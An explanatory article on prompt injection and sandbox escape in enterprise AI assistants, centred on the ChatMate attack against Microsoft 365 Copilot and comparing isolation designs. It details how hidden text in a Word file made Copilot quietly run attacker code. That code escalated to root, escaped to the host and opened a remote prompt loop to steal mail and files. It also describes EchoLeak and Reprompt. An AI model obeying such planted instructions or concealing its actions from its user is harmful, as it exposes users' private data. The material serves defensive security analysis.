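# Sandbox escape in AI assistants with access to company data, and how far containment can be relied on

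## What an enterprise assistant connects, and what its sandbox isolates

An enterprise AI assistant answers employees' questions using their company's own mail, files and chats. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employees open from inside Word, PowerPoint and other office programs, is one example. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The vendor connects the model to a search system, to tools such as web search, and often to a code interpreter, which lets the assistant write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet.

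Code that a model writes may be faulty, or hostile if someone has manipulated the model. Vendors therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from reaching anything else. The sandbox is one part of containment, the set of measures that limit what an assistant or its code can reach or send once an attacker has turned it against its user. In August 2026, Lahav, a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox. The way the assistant's parts fit together determines what such an escape puts at risk and what was already at risk.

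### One request, from question to answer

In a hypothetical case, an employee in purchasing can open 40,000 company files, including contracts, price lists, and some salary tables that a colleague shared too widely. A supplier sends her a Word document with its new terms, and she asks the assistant to summarise it.

According to Microsoft, Copilot "grounds" her question before sending it to the model. It searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's data in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the prompt. That material can include emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and anything the user attaches, according to Microsoft's support pages. The prompt therefore contains the employee's one sentence, the vendor's standing instructions, the supplier's document and perhaps three old emails about the same supplier. After the model writes a response,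 Copilot post-processes it before showing it to her. Microsoft lists further calls to Graph, security and compliance reviews, and the generation of commands for the app as part of this stage.

If she then asks for the yearly cost at the new prices, the model may write a short Python program and pass it to the code interpreter. The interpreter originally worked on files that users uploaded or attached. Microsoft's *RM519570* (2025), a product roadmap entry now marked "launched", describes its extension to files that Copilot Chat finds through company search. The interpreter can therefore receive a file that the employee didn't choose.

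### Why a document can give orders

Now suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and added a request for the salary tables to the document, in white text on a white page. The employee cannot see it, but the model receives it with everything else. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The assistant reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and gives hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as its example.

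A similar problem arises in SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never interpret the rest as one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have nowhere to apply an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens so far, and a token from the supplier's document is the same kind of thing as a token from the employee. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve it for interview.

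Developers mark where text came from by wrapping it in tags for roles such as system, user and tool output, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels and warnings are useful engineering practice but create no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it was assigning to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical text in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then tagged text written in the style of a user as tool output, the probes still rated it 76 to 88% likely to be user text in four models of 20 to 120 billion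 parameters.

Attacks succeeded more often when this misreading was stronger. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered least as the user's words and 70% where it registered most. Training does help. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. They attribute this resistance to models memorising familiar attacks, which would leave the models vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. It is unknown whether the explanation holds for the largest commercial models, because the probes need access to a model's internals.

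In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how models handle harmless conflicts between instructions, such as two different rules for naming a field. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model, across 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time. In separate messages, that advantage shrank in every configuration, and in 16 of them the later message won more often. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy won less often in the system message, where it should carry the most authority, than when the same text was sent first as a labelled user message. This was true in every configuration. Results varied considerably between models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had been trained to rank their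 sources, mostly followed the operator when they acted at all.

None of this involved an attacker, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Using a keyword count, Laddha and colleagues found that when replies followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. The employee's summary could therefore easily arrive with no hint that the document contained instructions.

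### The code's boundary and the data's boundary

An assistant's sandbox is separate from the boundary around the company's data, though people who hear that an assistant "runs in a sandbox" tend to assume that the sandbox also keeps the data from leaving.

The execution boundary isolates the code the assistant runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, each run of Copilot's code interpreter starts in a fresh virtual machine, separate from other sessions and from the core Copilot services. The machine allows no network traffic in or out, and the system destroys it when the session ends. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, the interpreter can access only the customer data provided in the prompt, according to the company's FAQ.

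The permission boundary limits which data the assistant may read. Copilot works with delegated permissions, meaning it acts with the access rights of the user it works for. Microsoft calls this a "user identity-based access boundary". If an employee cannot open the board's minutes, neither can her assistant. But the boundary does not narrow to fit her request. If she has access to 40,000 files and asks for a summary of one, the assistant can still open all of them.

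Assistants from other vendors reach the same files through connectors, which Microsoft says either copy content out of Microsoft 365 or query it live. Copying adds a problem, because the copy may still carry the old permissions after an employee loses access to the original. Microsoft has a commercial interest in making rival assistants look risky, but the problem with copies is real.

A sandbox enforces only the execution boundary. When the hidden paragraph makes the assistant search for salary tables, the search goes through Graph, outside the sandbox, and uses the employee's own rights, so every access check passes. The assistant does this without running any code or escaping the sandbox.

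A Copilot flaw called EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, followed this pattern. According to the paper *EchoLeak* (2025), an outsider could plant instructions by sending an email. Copilot would later retrieve that email while answering an ordinary question and put confidential data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's app then fetched the image without a click, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack didn't use the code interpreter, so even a flawless sandbox would not have stopped it. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

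Tightening an employee's file permissions does not limit code that escapes its sandbox onto one of the vendor's machines, because those permissions do not control what that machine can reach.

### Kernels, hosts and tenants

The strength of the execution boundary depends on what the code inside it shares with the outside. Ordinary programs reach the disk and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host or node. Containers use few resources and start quickly, but a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides up the hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine. A sandbox escape happens when code inside a sandbox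 gains the ability to act outside it. An attacker may also need privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than one was given, up to those of its administrator, known as root.

These services are shared, so the sandbox has to protect each tenant, meaning each customer organisation, from the others, and the vendor from all of them. Product names are a poor guide to how it does this. Microsoft's Azure Container Apps, for example, runs each code-interpreter session inside its own boundary under Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, according to InfoQ's *Azure Logic Apps Adds Sandboxed Code Interpreters to Agent Workflows* (2026). Containers can also run inside a virtual machine. Someone judging an assistant needs to know which layer the vendor relies on to hold hostile code, and what that layer can reach.

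### Three conditions for data theft

Neither boundary determines whether data can get out, which is what worries most companies. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term prompt injection, proposed a simple test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). By this test, an assistant is open to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off. The employee's assistant meets the first two conditions because it has her 40,000 files and the supplier's document, but it takes more work to establish whether it meets the third.

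The code interpreter has no network connection, but other parts of the assistant can still allow egress, meaning traffic that leaves an environment for an outside network. The assistant may search the web, write emails, or show an answer containing a link or an image. Any of these can be used for exfiltration, which is moving data to someone who is not entitled to it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, interpreted the Copilot flaw as another instance of this pattern. In May 2026 Willison noted another in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from outside servers and leak data with the request.

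Data can also leave from systems outside the company's premises. Researchers demonstrated an attack named Shadowleak on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while it was connected to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the outgoing request came from the research agent on the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers could miss it entirely.

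Willison's remedy is to remove one of the conditions. Reading private files and outside documents is most of what a workplace assistant is for, so blocking its ways of sending data out usually sacrifices the least usefulness. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests. On a help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. Willison's test doesn't cover this because it is about theft. An attacker can use the hidden paragraph to make the assistant describe a price rise as a discount without needing a private file or a way to send data out.

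### Containment as a backstop

The first defence is to stop the model from acting on planted instructions. Microsoft runs classifiers that try to detect and block injections at several layers, and uses other defences to limit the damage from those that get through. EchoLeak got past the classifiers. More recent results look better. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode". None of the 720 attempts against three Anthropic models succeeded.

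Willison, who reported the result in August 2026, wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of the safeguard could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package when the installation looks like a routine step. Even if the 720 tries had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.4% (the usual upper bound is three divided by the number of tries). They were not independent, since they covered only 72 scenarios. The test also used a programming agent rather than an office assistant. It is good evidence that models have become harder to hijack, but only weak evidence that hijacking them is impossible.

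Containment can therefore serve as a backstop, a safeguard meant to hold when earlier ones have failed. Treating it this way means assuming that the supplier's document has already fooled the assistant, then asking what the assistant can reach and where it can send data. For this, David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, which are rules in ordinary software that do not depend on the model's judgement. A rule that blocks a network connection works the same way whether or not the model has been fooled. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

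The Indian Express, in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, quotes Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft's security business, as saying in October 2026 that frontier models "cannot be trusted" as she announced products to control them. Her reason was that training rewards models for getting results, which is a different worry from injected instructions. In both cases, containment has to work without the model's cooperation.

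## How one document got out of the Microsoft 365 Copilot sandbox

ChatMate is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a Word file to let an outsider type prompts into the victim's assistant. Lahav found the flaws it used, and Microsoft fixed them before he published the method in August 2026. Code from the document ran in the sandbox, gained root there, took control of the host through a faulty service, and used the host's internet connection to reach the attacker. Lahav also described the attempts that failed, so his account shows which parts of the containment held.

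### A form for Copilot to fill in

In the example Lahav gave at the Black Hat security conference, John is about to sign a contract when the other company emails him a long form. It is five o'clock on a Friday, so he hands the form to his assistant, Copilot, according to an attendee's notes titled *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*. The visible text reads like routine business, but the attacker has hidden instructions from John behind a white rectangle, where Copilot can still read them.

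John had to upload the file himself. Other ways of bringing outside text into Copilot could also have worked, such as an email like the one EchoLeak used, and the later stages would have been the same.

The hidden text contained instructions for Copilot to run some Python code without mentioning it to John. Copilot normally refused to run code that inspected the environment it ran in, but Lahav could usually get it to run such code by presenting the code as part of a harmless task.

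At this point the sandbox itself was intact and doing the job Microsoft built it for. *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* (Chu, 2024), a Microsoft announcement, reports that Copilot runs the code it generates in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a service that rents out disposable sandboxes. Copilot used more than 400,000 of these sessions a day at the time. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* recommends the service for code that could harm the host or other users.

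The check on the code was an extra safeguard, and customers should not rely on it. Microsoft promises "strict constraints" against system-level commands in Copilot Studio. Lahav ran such commands in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the check was based on the code's apparent purpose.

### Root in a container with no network

The code ran under an ordinary user account inside a container. Lahav tried to get out and mostly failed. The container had no internet connection and, by design, could not look up internet addresses. A local proxy refused every request. A dozen public and Azure address-lookup servers timed out, as did the internal Azure service that gives a machine information about itself. He could not reach other Copilot sessions, either on his own account or on another. The helper programs ran under the same ordinary account as his code, so taking them over would have gained him nothing.

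Microsoft documents two of these limits: the default ban on outbound requests and the isolation between sessions. Both held while the code stayed in the container.

A simple mistake gave Lahav root. When the sandbox starts, a script running as root launches everything else in it, and ordinary users could edit that script. This breaks the basic rule that a less privileged account must not be able to change anything a more privileged account executes. Whatever Lahav added to the script would run as root if he could get the script to continue.

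Getting the method to work took him longer than finding the flaw. The platform discarded the whole sandbox whenever its main services stopped, which happened in all his first attempts. He then rebuilt the environment on his own machine and saw that one service was failing to restart. After he fixed that, the method also worked in Copilot.

Root access brought him no closer to the victim's mail, because the container was disposable and still had no network, but it let him watch the traffic inside the sandbox. One captured request contained the name of Azure's dynamic sessions product. He opened an Azure account, rented the same environment, and found that his root exploit worked there unchanged. He could then use ordinary scripts instead of running each command through a chatbot. Microsoft had announced in Chu's 2024 post that Copilot used dynamic sessions, so an attacker who had read it could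 have started with that knowledge.

### The faulty service on the host

While mapping the sandbox, Lahav had noticed a service that accepted connections from his code but belonged to a process he couldn't see. It returned "not found" for every request he tried. He later found the same service on plain Azure Container Apps and on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), Microsoft's hosted version of Kubernetes, which is software that distributes containers over many machines. The service therefore belonged to infrastructure that all these products share.

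Lahav could automatically try millions of requests on his own container, and one worked. It made the service store a configuration under a name the caller chose. The service used that name as a location on a disk and did not stop it from pointing outside the folder meant for such files. Lahav could make the service create files, but he could not see the disk and did not know which machine it belonged to. He put the project aside for about a month.

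The service returned an error when a file already existed at the chosen location and reported success when none did, so Lahav could find out which files were there by trying many names. Some were files that cloud virtual machines create when they first start, which an application container would not normally have. The service was writing to the host as root.

He traced it to Azure Container Runtime, the component behind artifact streaming. According to Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026), artifact streaming lets AKS fetch only the parts of a container image needed to start the container. The faulty service wrote the files that specify where the host fetches images.

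Lahav counts three flaws in the service. It did not authenticate callers, so any program that could reach it could use it. It accepted names that led outside its own folder (path traversal). It also copied the name into a configuration file without checking for extra lines, so a caller could insert content there. Together, these flaws let him write almost anything to almost any file on the host with root's rights. He used them to change a file that makes the operating system load additional code into newly started programs, and the host soon ran his code as root.

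Lahav also used the folder through which files enter and leave the sandbox. It was on the host's disk, so both the sandbox and the host could open it. He first used it to read what the service was writing, and later to pass commands and results between the two. He doesn't list the folder among the flaws. A sandbox that analyses uploaded files needs a folder like this, but it also connects the sandbox to the host without a network.

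It is less clear whether the escape crossed the boundary that Microsoft advertises. Microsoft describes each session as "fully isolated" by its hypervisor, Hyper-V. Lahav's write-up doesn't mention Hyper-V, but describes leaving a container and arriving on a virtual machine that no other customer was using. If Hyper-V isolated that whole machine, its boundary held, and Lahav was still one boundary away from other customers. If Hyper-V separated the container from the machine, the faulty service let him bypass it. The first explanation fits better with the absence of other customers on the machine, but neither his write-up nor Microsoft's advisory on the flaw settles the question.

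### The host's internet connection

With root on the host, Lahav first looked for other tenants' containers and found none. He then found that the host could connect to the internet. The host needs some outside connection to download container images and communicate with Azure's management systems. Microsoft had applied the network limits to the container but not to the host.

He used the connection to copy out documents that users had uploaded for analysis. The leak was small because it covered only the files that passed through the sandbox in the session he had attacked. Almost none of the mail, chats and calendars that Copilot can search enters the sandbox. For about a week he thought the attack could go no further.

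Then he realised that the attacker could also send text in the other direction. Besides asking Copilot to run code, the hidden text in the Word file told it to treat the program's output as new instructions and to return the results to the sandbox. That created a loop:

1. The attacker types a prompt, which travels over the internet to the attacker's program on the host.
2. The program passes the prompt into the sandbox through the shared folder.
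3. The sandbox returns the prompt to Copilot as the output of the code it has run.
4. Copilot follows the prompt, using John's permissions to search his mail, files or calendar.
5. Copilot sends its answer into the sandbox, and the answer reaches the attacker by the same route.

The loop could continue until Copilot reached its turn limit. In the conference demonstration, the attacker asked what was on the victim's calendar, learned of a meeting about acquiring a company, and then asked about that company. At a press briefing in Tokyo, Lahav showed a request for every document containing passwords, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026). The victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded document.

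Copilot could already open John's mail through its delegated permissions. The escape added a way for the attacker to get the data out and to choose each question after reading the previous answer. The attack is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the interpreter can use only the data that the assistant gives it, because Copilot gave it the mail on the attacker's instructions.

Copilot could not edit files, according to *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, so Lahav ruled out ransomware and concentrated on data theft.

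### "Remote prompt execution" and its closest precedent

Lahav calls this kind of attack remote prompt execution, by analogy with remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. By his definition, the attacker can repeatedly send prompts to a victim's signed-in assistant, read the output and adapt the next prompt, all without any further action by the victim. He presents ChatMate as the first documented case.

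In January 2026, the security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link whose address contains a prompt. Copilot then fetches more instructions from the attacker's server, which can base each one on the previous answer. Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attackers had it perform each action twice.

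Lahav acknowledges that the two attacks are closely related. In Reprompt, Varonis had a server send the follow-up instructions, whereas in ChatMate a person types each prompt and sees the complete answer. Whether that makes ChatMate the first of its kind depends on Rubrik's own definition. The route out matters more for judging a sandbox. Reprompt used an internet function that Microsoft had deliberately given Copilot, while ChatMate opened a connection from an environment that was supposed to have none.

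### Which rule failed at each stage

Lahav counts five issues. He places two in Azure Dynamic Sessions and three in Azure Container Runtime:

- Azure Dynamic Sessions: privilege escalation to root inside the sandbox.
- Azure Dynamic Sessions: exposure of the host's network.
- Azure Container Runtime: missing authentication.
- Azure Container Runtime: path traversal.
- Azure Container Runtime: injection of content into a configuration file.

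The four affected products are Azure Kubernetes Service, Azure Container Apps, Azure Dynamic Sessions and Microsoft Copilot. Copilot is affected because it runs on the other products. None of the five issues is in Copilot's own software.

The table also includes the two stages at which the model followed planted text, which are not among the five issues. Microsoft has published the number of the fixed AKS version but has not described the fix, so the remedies in the last column are inferred from the flaws.

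| Stage | Boundary meant to hold | Design rule broken | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot follows hidden text in a Word file | The line between the user's request and the content of a document | Outside content must not act as instructions | No complete remedy exists; filters stop some attempts |
| Copilot runs the attacker's code | The check on submitted code | A safeguard must not depend on what code appears to be for | A stricter check might have delayed it; the sandbox exists for code that gets through |
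| The code gains root in the container | The line between an ordinary user and root | Ordinary users must not be able to change a script that root runs | Making the start-up script read-only for ordinary users |
| The code gains root on the host | The container's separation from the host | A privileged service must authenticate callers and check their input | Authentication, input checks, and no route from the sandbox to the service |
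| The host connects to the attacker | The ban on network traffic from the sandbox | Network limits must cover the host as well as the container | A short list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the host |
| The attacker exchanges prompts and answers with Copilot | The line between a program's output and the user's instructions | Output from untrusted code must not direct the assistant | The user's approval before such output can trigger a search or send private data to the sandbox |

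Fixing the start-up script and the host service is routine engineering. Limiting the host's traffic needs more care, because an attacker with root on the host can switch off a filter that runs there. The limit has to be enforced in the surrounding network, somewhere the host doesn't control.

In *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, Lahav advises cloud operators to restrict containers' access to the host's network and to hold internal services to the same standard as public ones. The engineers who built the faulty service did not intend sandboxed code to reach it, which may explain why it lacked authentication. In Tokyo, Lahav said that an AI sandbox is in principle the same as older forms of containment, and that this one had exposed more to attack than it needed to.

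### An earlier root finding that gained "absolutely nothing"

*How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes how the Dutch security company Eye Security gained root in this kind of sandbox in April 2025, before Lahav did. Bernard's and Lahav's accounts mention the same start-up script, shared folder and program for passing code into the sandbox, so the researchers were almost certainly looking at versions of one system.

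The 2025 flaw also depended on write permissions. Every two seconds, a script running as root called a standard system tool by name, without its full path. The operating system looks for such a tool in a list of folders, in order, and ordinary users could write to a folder near the front of the list. Bernard's team put a program with the tool's name in that folder, and the script ran it as root.

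Bernard said root access had gained the team "Absolutely nothing!" They found no files in root's home folder and no interesting logs. Breaking out of the container "looked out of the question", because every known method already had a patch. Microsoft rated the flaw moderate and fixed it by July 2025. Microsoft pays rewards only for important and critical flaws, so Eye Security received an acknowledgement but no money.

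Less than seven months after that fix, Lahav reported another way for an ordinary user to change what root runs during the same start-up process. It is unknown whether users could already edit the main script in 2025. Either way, Microsoft had fixed one instance of a mistake without making sure the start-up process had no others.

One can read such a finding as harmless in itself, because the container held nothing of value, had no network and would soon disappear. Microsoft rated the flaw by what Bernard's team could show. If vendors instead rated every flaw by what an attacker might one day combine it with, many would count as critical and the ratings would be of little use. Lahav's experience partly supports this view, since even after he had gained root and found the path traversal, he considered his results to have "absolutely zero real-world impact".

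The other reading is that root in the container is one step in an attack and becomes useful when combined with another flaw. In *ChatMate*, the summary of his talk for the CODE BLUE conference, Lahav (2026) says he escalated to root "to unlock a hidden attack surface". Root let him watch the traffic, from which he learned which product he was in, and that led him to the host service. On this reading, the team in 2025 also had root but lacked the next flaw.

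Lahav's write-up only partly supports the second reading. The host service had already answered his requests when he was an ordinary user, and ordinary code could use the shared folder. Root access helped him investigate, and his finished exploit includes it, but he doesn't show that the escape to the host required it. The same host flaw might have allowed an escape even if the sandbox's start-up script had been perfectly protected.

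A moderate rating was therefore reasonable as a measure of what an attacker could take in 2025. A company relying on the sandbox also needed to know what kept an attacker with root access from reaching the host. Bernard's team had tried known escape methods, and none had worked. Those tests could not have found the flaw that allowed an escape in 2026, because it was not yet public.

### How strong the evidence is

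The main demonstration video does not show a complete live attack. Lahav recorded it after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and he says that only the internet connection to the attacker is simulated. The fix also closed the route from the sandbox to the host, so the simulation presumably includes that route too. He shows the escape to the host in a separate recording, and he writes that he sent uploaded documents out over the host's network.

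There is therefore some evidence for each step in the chain, and the steps fit together. But the evidence doesn't establish how reliably the whole chain would have worked against real users. Lahav gives no success rate for the hidden text. In rare cases Copilot examined his disguised code without running it and then declined, and an attacker who depends on one upload by one victim may not get a second try.

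Rubrik sells security products, and *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reported that it introduced tools for governing AI agents in the week of the conference. Its claims become broader the further they are from Lahav's technical account. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), a post for business readers on Rubrik's site, calls the attack "nearly impossible to detect and relatively easy to do". The finished exploit may well be easy to run, but building it required chaining separate flaws, and the specialist who did so had two decades of experience and gave up on it for a month.

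John would have noticed nothing, and his employer could not have seen traffic from Microsoft's host. Microsoft runs that host and could look for an unfamiliar program connecting to an unfamiliar server. Neither Rubrik nor Microsoft has reported testing whether monitoring would have caught this.

Joe Hladik, who heads Rubrik's research group, told SiliconANGLE that the technique could apply to other AI assistants. The prompt loop might work on any assistant that follows instructions in a program's output, if the program has some connection to the outside. The host flaw was in Azure's infrastructure, and Rubrik has not shown an equivalent at another vendor.

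### What Microsoft's advisory confirms

Microsoft's record of the flaw is narrower than Rubrik's, but Microsoft confirms the central technical claim in Lahav's account. The host flaw is listed as CVE-2026-32193 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), published on 9 June, credits Lahav and rates the flaw critical on Microsoft's own scale. According to Microsoft, someone running an untrusted container could send requests to a host service "not intended for unauthenticated access", break out of the container and take control of the machine.

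The advisory lists only AKS as affected and doesn't mention Copilot, dynamic sessions, planted text or the prompt loop. The same is true of MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), a Spanish government record last changed in late July. A customer searching these records for Copilot flaws would not have found this one.

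Microsoft also says the attacker's container must use a setting called hostNetwork, which makes it share the host's network connections instead of having its own. Lahav's account is less direct but compatible. He lists "host-network exposure" as one of the two issues in Dynamic Sessions, and he names an app exposed to the host network as a condition for attacks on AKS. Neither Microsoft nor Lahav explains how Copilot's container could share the host's network and still be cut off from the internet. Filters on the container's traffic are one possible explanation, and Lahav thought he could probably have opened the container's network once he had root on the host.

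They differ more on who could carry out an attack. Microsoft's scenario involves an attacker who can already run a container. Lahav argues that a flaw in a legitimate application would be enough if it let an outsider choose what requests the application sends, because the application could then reach the host service. Microsoft's severity score also assumes that no user has to do anything. That is correct for the host flaw alone, but Lahav's demonstration of ChatMate needed John to upload a file.

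Microsoft repaired the systems underlying Copilot, in mid-April according to Lahav and by mid-March according to Villamil, so Copilot customers did not have to act. Companies that run their own containers on AKS must upgrade the software image on their machines, which Microsoft marks as required.

Neither company reports any attack on a real customer. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and unlikely to be, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 10 June. Both assessments were made about two months before Lahav published his method. Copilot no longer has the flaw, but AKS machines that still run an older image do, and the method for exploiting it is now public.

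## Choosing how to isolate the code an assistant runs

Lahav escaped from a container, but it remains unclear whether he also got past a hypervisor. Someone choosing an assistant needs to know what isolates the code it runs, because every form of isolation depends on some other software being free of flaws. The options differ in how much software they depend on and how easily hostile code can reach it.

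Technical terms can mislead a buyer as easily as product names. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of the subject, notes that early researchers sometimes called containers virtual machines, and that people later called virtual machines containers. Wheeler (2014), in *Cloud Security*, complained that many people think the two are the same. A buyer does better to ask whether the assistant's code shares a kernel with the host machine. If it does, the code is in a container or something weaker, whatever the vendor calls it.

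### From a restricted process to a separate machine

A restricted process is an ordinary program with some of its rights removed by the operating system. A program makes requests to the kernel through system calls, and the kernel can refuse them. This contains the program as long as the calls it can still make do not let it reach a flaw in the kernel, and the rules have no gaps.

Some coding agents rely on a denylist of forbidden commands, a much weaker restriction because it checks how a command is worded, while a kernel rule blocks what the command does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub. The testers had a language model propose ways around the lists, then ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

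A container goes further than a restricted process by giving a group of processes its own view of the files, network and other processes, and by capping the memory and processor time they can use. These measures were designed largely to keep programs from interfering with each other, and they do little against an attacker. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from 2018 in which these measures stopped only 22% of privilege-escalation attacks, while the kernel's additional security mechanisms, such as filters on system calls, stopped 68%. Operators can switch these mechanisms off, and some do so to run a program that otherwise won't work.

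Even a carefully configured container depends on the host's whole kernel and on the runtime, the program that creates containers. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use. Runc had left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a specially built container could follow to the host's files. The maintainers patched runc to close its own access to the outside before untrusted code runs, as any program that sets up a sandbox must.

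Google's gVisor sits between the container and the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, meaning that it does a kernel's job while running as an ordinary program. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. An attacker generally has to find a flaw in gVisor first and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. The extra layer slows programs that open many files, and a program that needs a kernel feature gVisor doesn't implement may not run.

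A microVM has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker must find a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor, or the software that imitates a disk and a network card. Amazon's Firecracker imitates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines so that operators can keep their usual container tools. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much of the open-source software for agents uses ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

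A virtual machine still forwards some operations to its host, such as storing a file. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Xiao and colleagues that used these operations to get around Firecracker and Kata. Tests published on the Hansen Partnership blog also complicate the usual ranking. They measured how much of the host's kernel code ran under each design, on the theory that running more code exposes more flaws. Nabla, an experimental container design that allows very few system calls, used less kernel code than the hypervisor-based designs in every test. According to the blog, the method works less well for hypervisors, because helper programs outside the virtual machine do part of the work. The results are also several years old, but they suggest that an unusually strict container can expose less than a carelessly built virtual machine.

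Code on a dedicated machine shares neither a kernel nor a processor with anyone else's work, which also rules out attacks that read another customer's secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. Code that takes over the machine can still attack whatever the machine connects to, and it may survive until the next job unless the operator wipes the machine first.

| Option | What must be free of flaws | Cost | When it suits |
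|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's kernel and the rules on the process | Almost none | Code the user already trusts, or an inner layer of a stronger sandbox |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, the runtime and the configuration | Very little; runs nearly all Linux programs | A company's own code, on a machine with nothing else of value |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, then the part of the host's kernel it uses | Slower file and network operations; some programs fail | Short analysis jobs where a hypervisor is unavailable |
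| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the processor | Memory for a second kernel; a fraction of a second to start; hardware that supports virtualisation | Code from strangers, and many customers on one machine |
| Dedicated machine | The machine's connections and its management software | A whole machine per job; often minutes to start or wipe | A few jobs with exceptionally sensitive data |

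The overheads in the table are general tendencies, not measurements. Those in Rashidi's survey of 39 papers come from separate experiments on other designs. IsolateGPT, which separates an assistant's third-party apps from one another, added less than 30% overhead to most of the queries its developers tested. DeltaBox reduced the time to save or restore a sandbox's state to a few milliseconds. A builder can't use either figure to predict how gVisor or a microVM would perform, and so has to time the candidates on the company's own files and programs.

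For an office assistant, a microVM's extra startup time and memory are poor reasons to choose an ordinary container instead. The user already waits for the model to write the code, and a provider can shorten the startup delay by keeping some sandboxes running in reserve. At the 2024 rate of 400,000 Copilot sessions a day, about 2,800 would run at once on average if each lasted ten minutes (400,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day). If each needed an extra 50 megabytes, the total would be about 140 gigabytes, which fits in one large server. The session length and the 50 megabytes are assumptions, and demand peaks during office hours, but even ten times as much memory would be a small expense for a service of that size.

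### The UK's minimum for untrusted code

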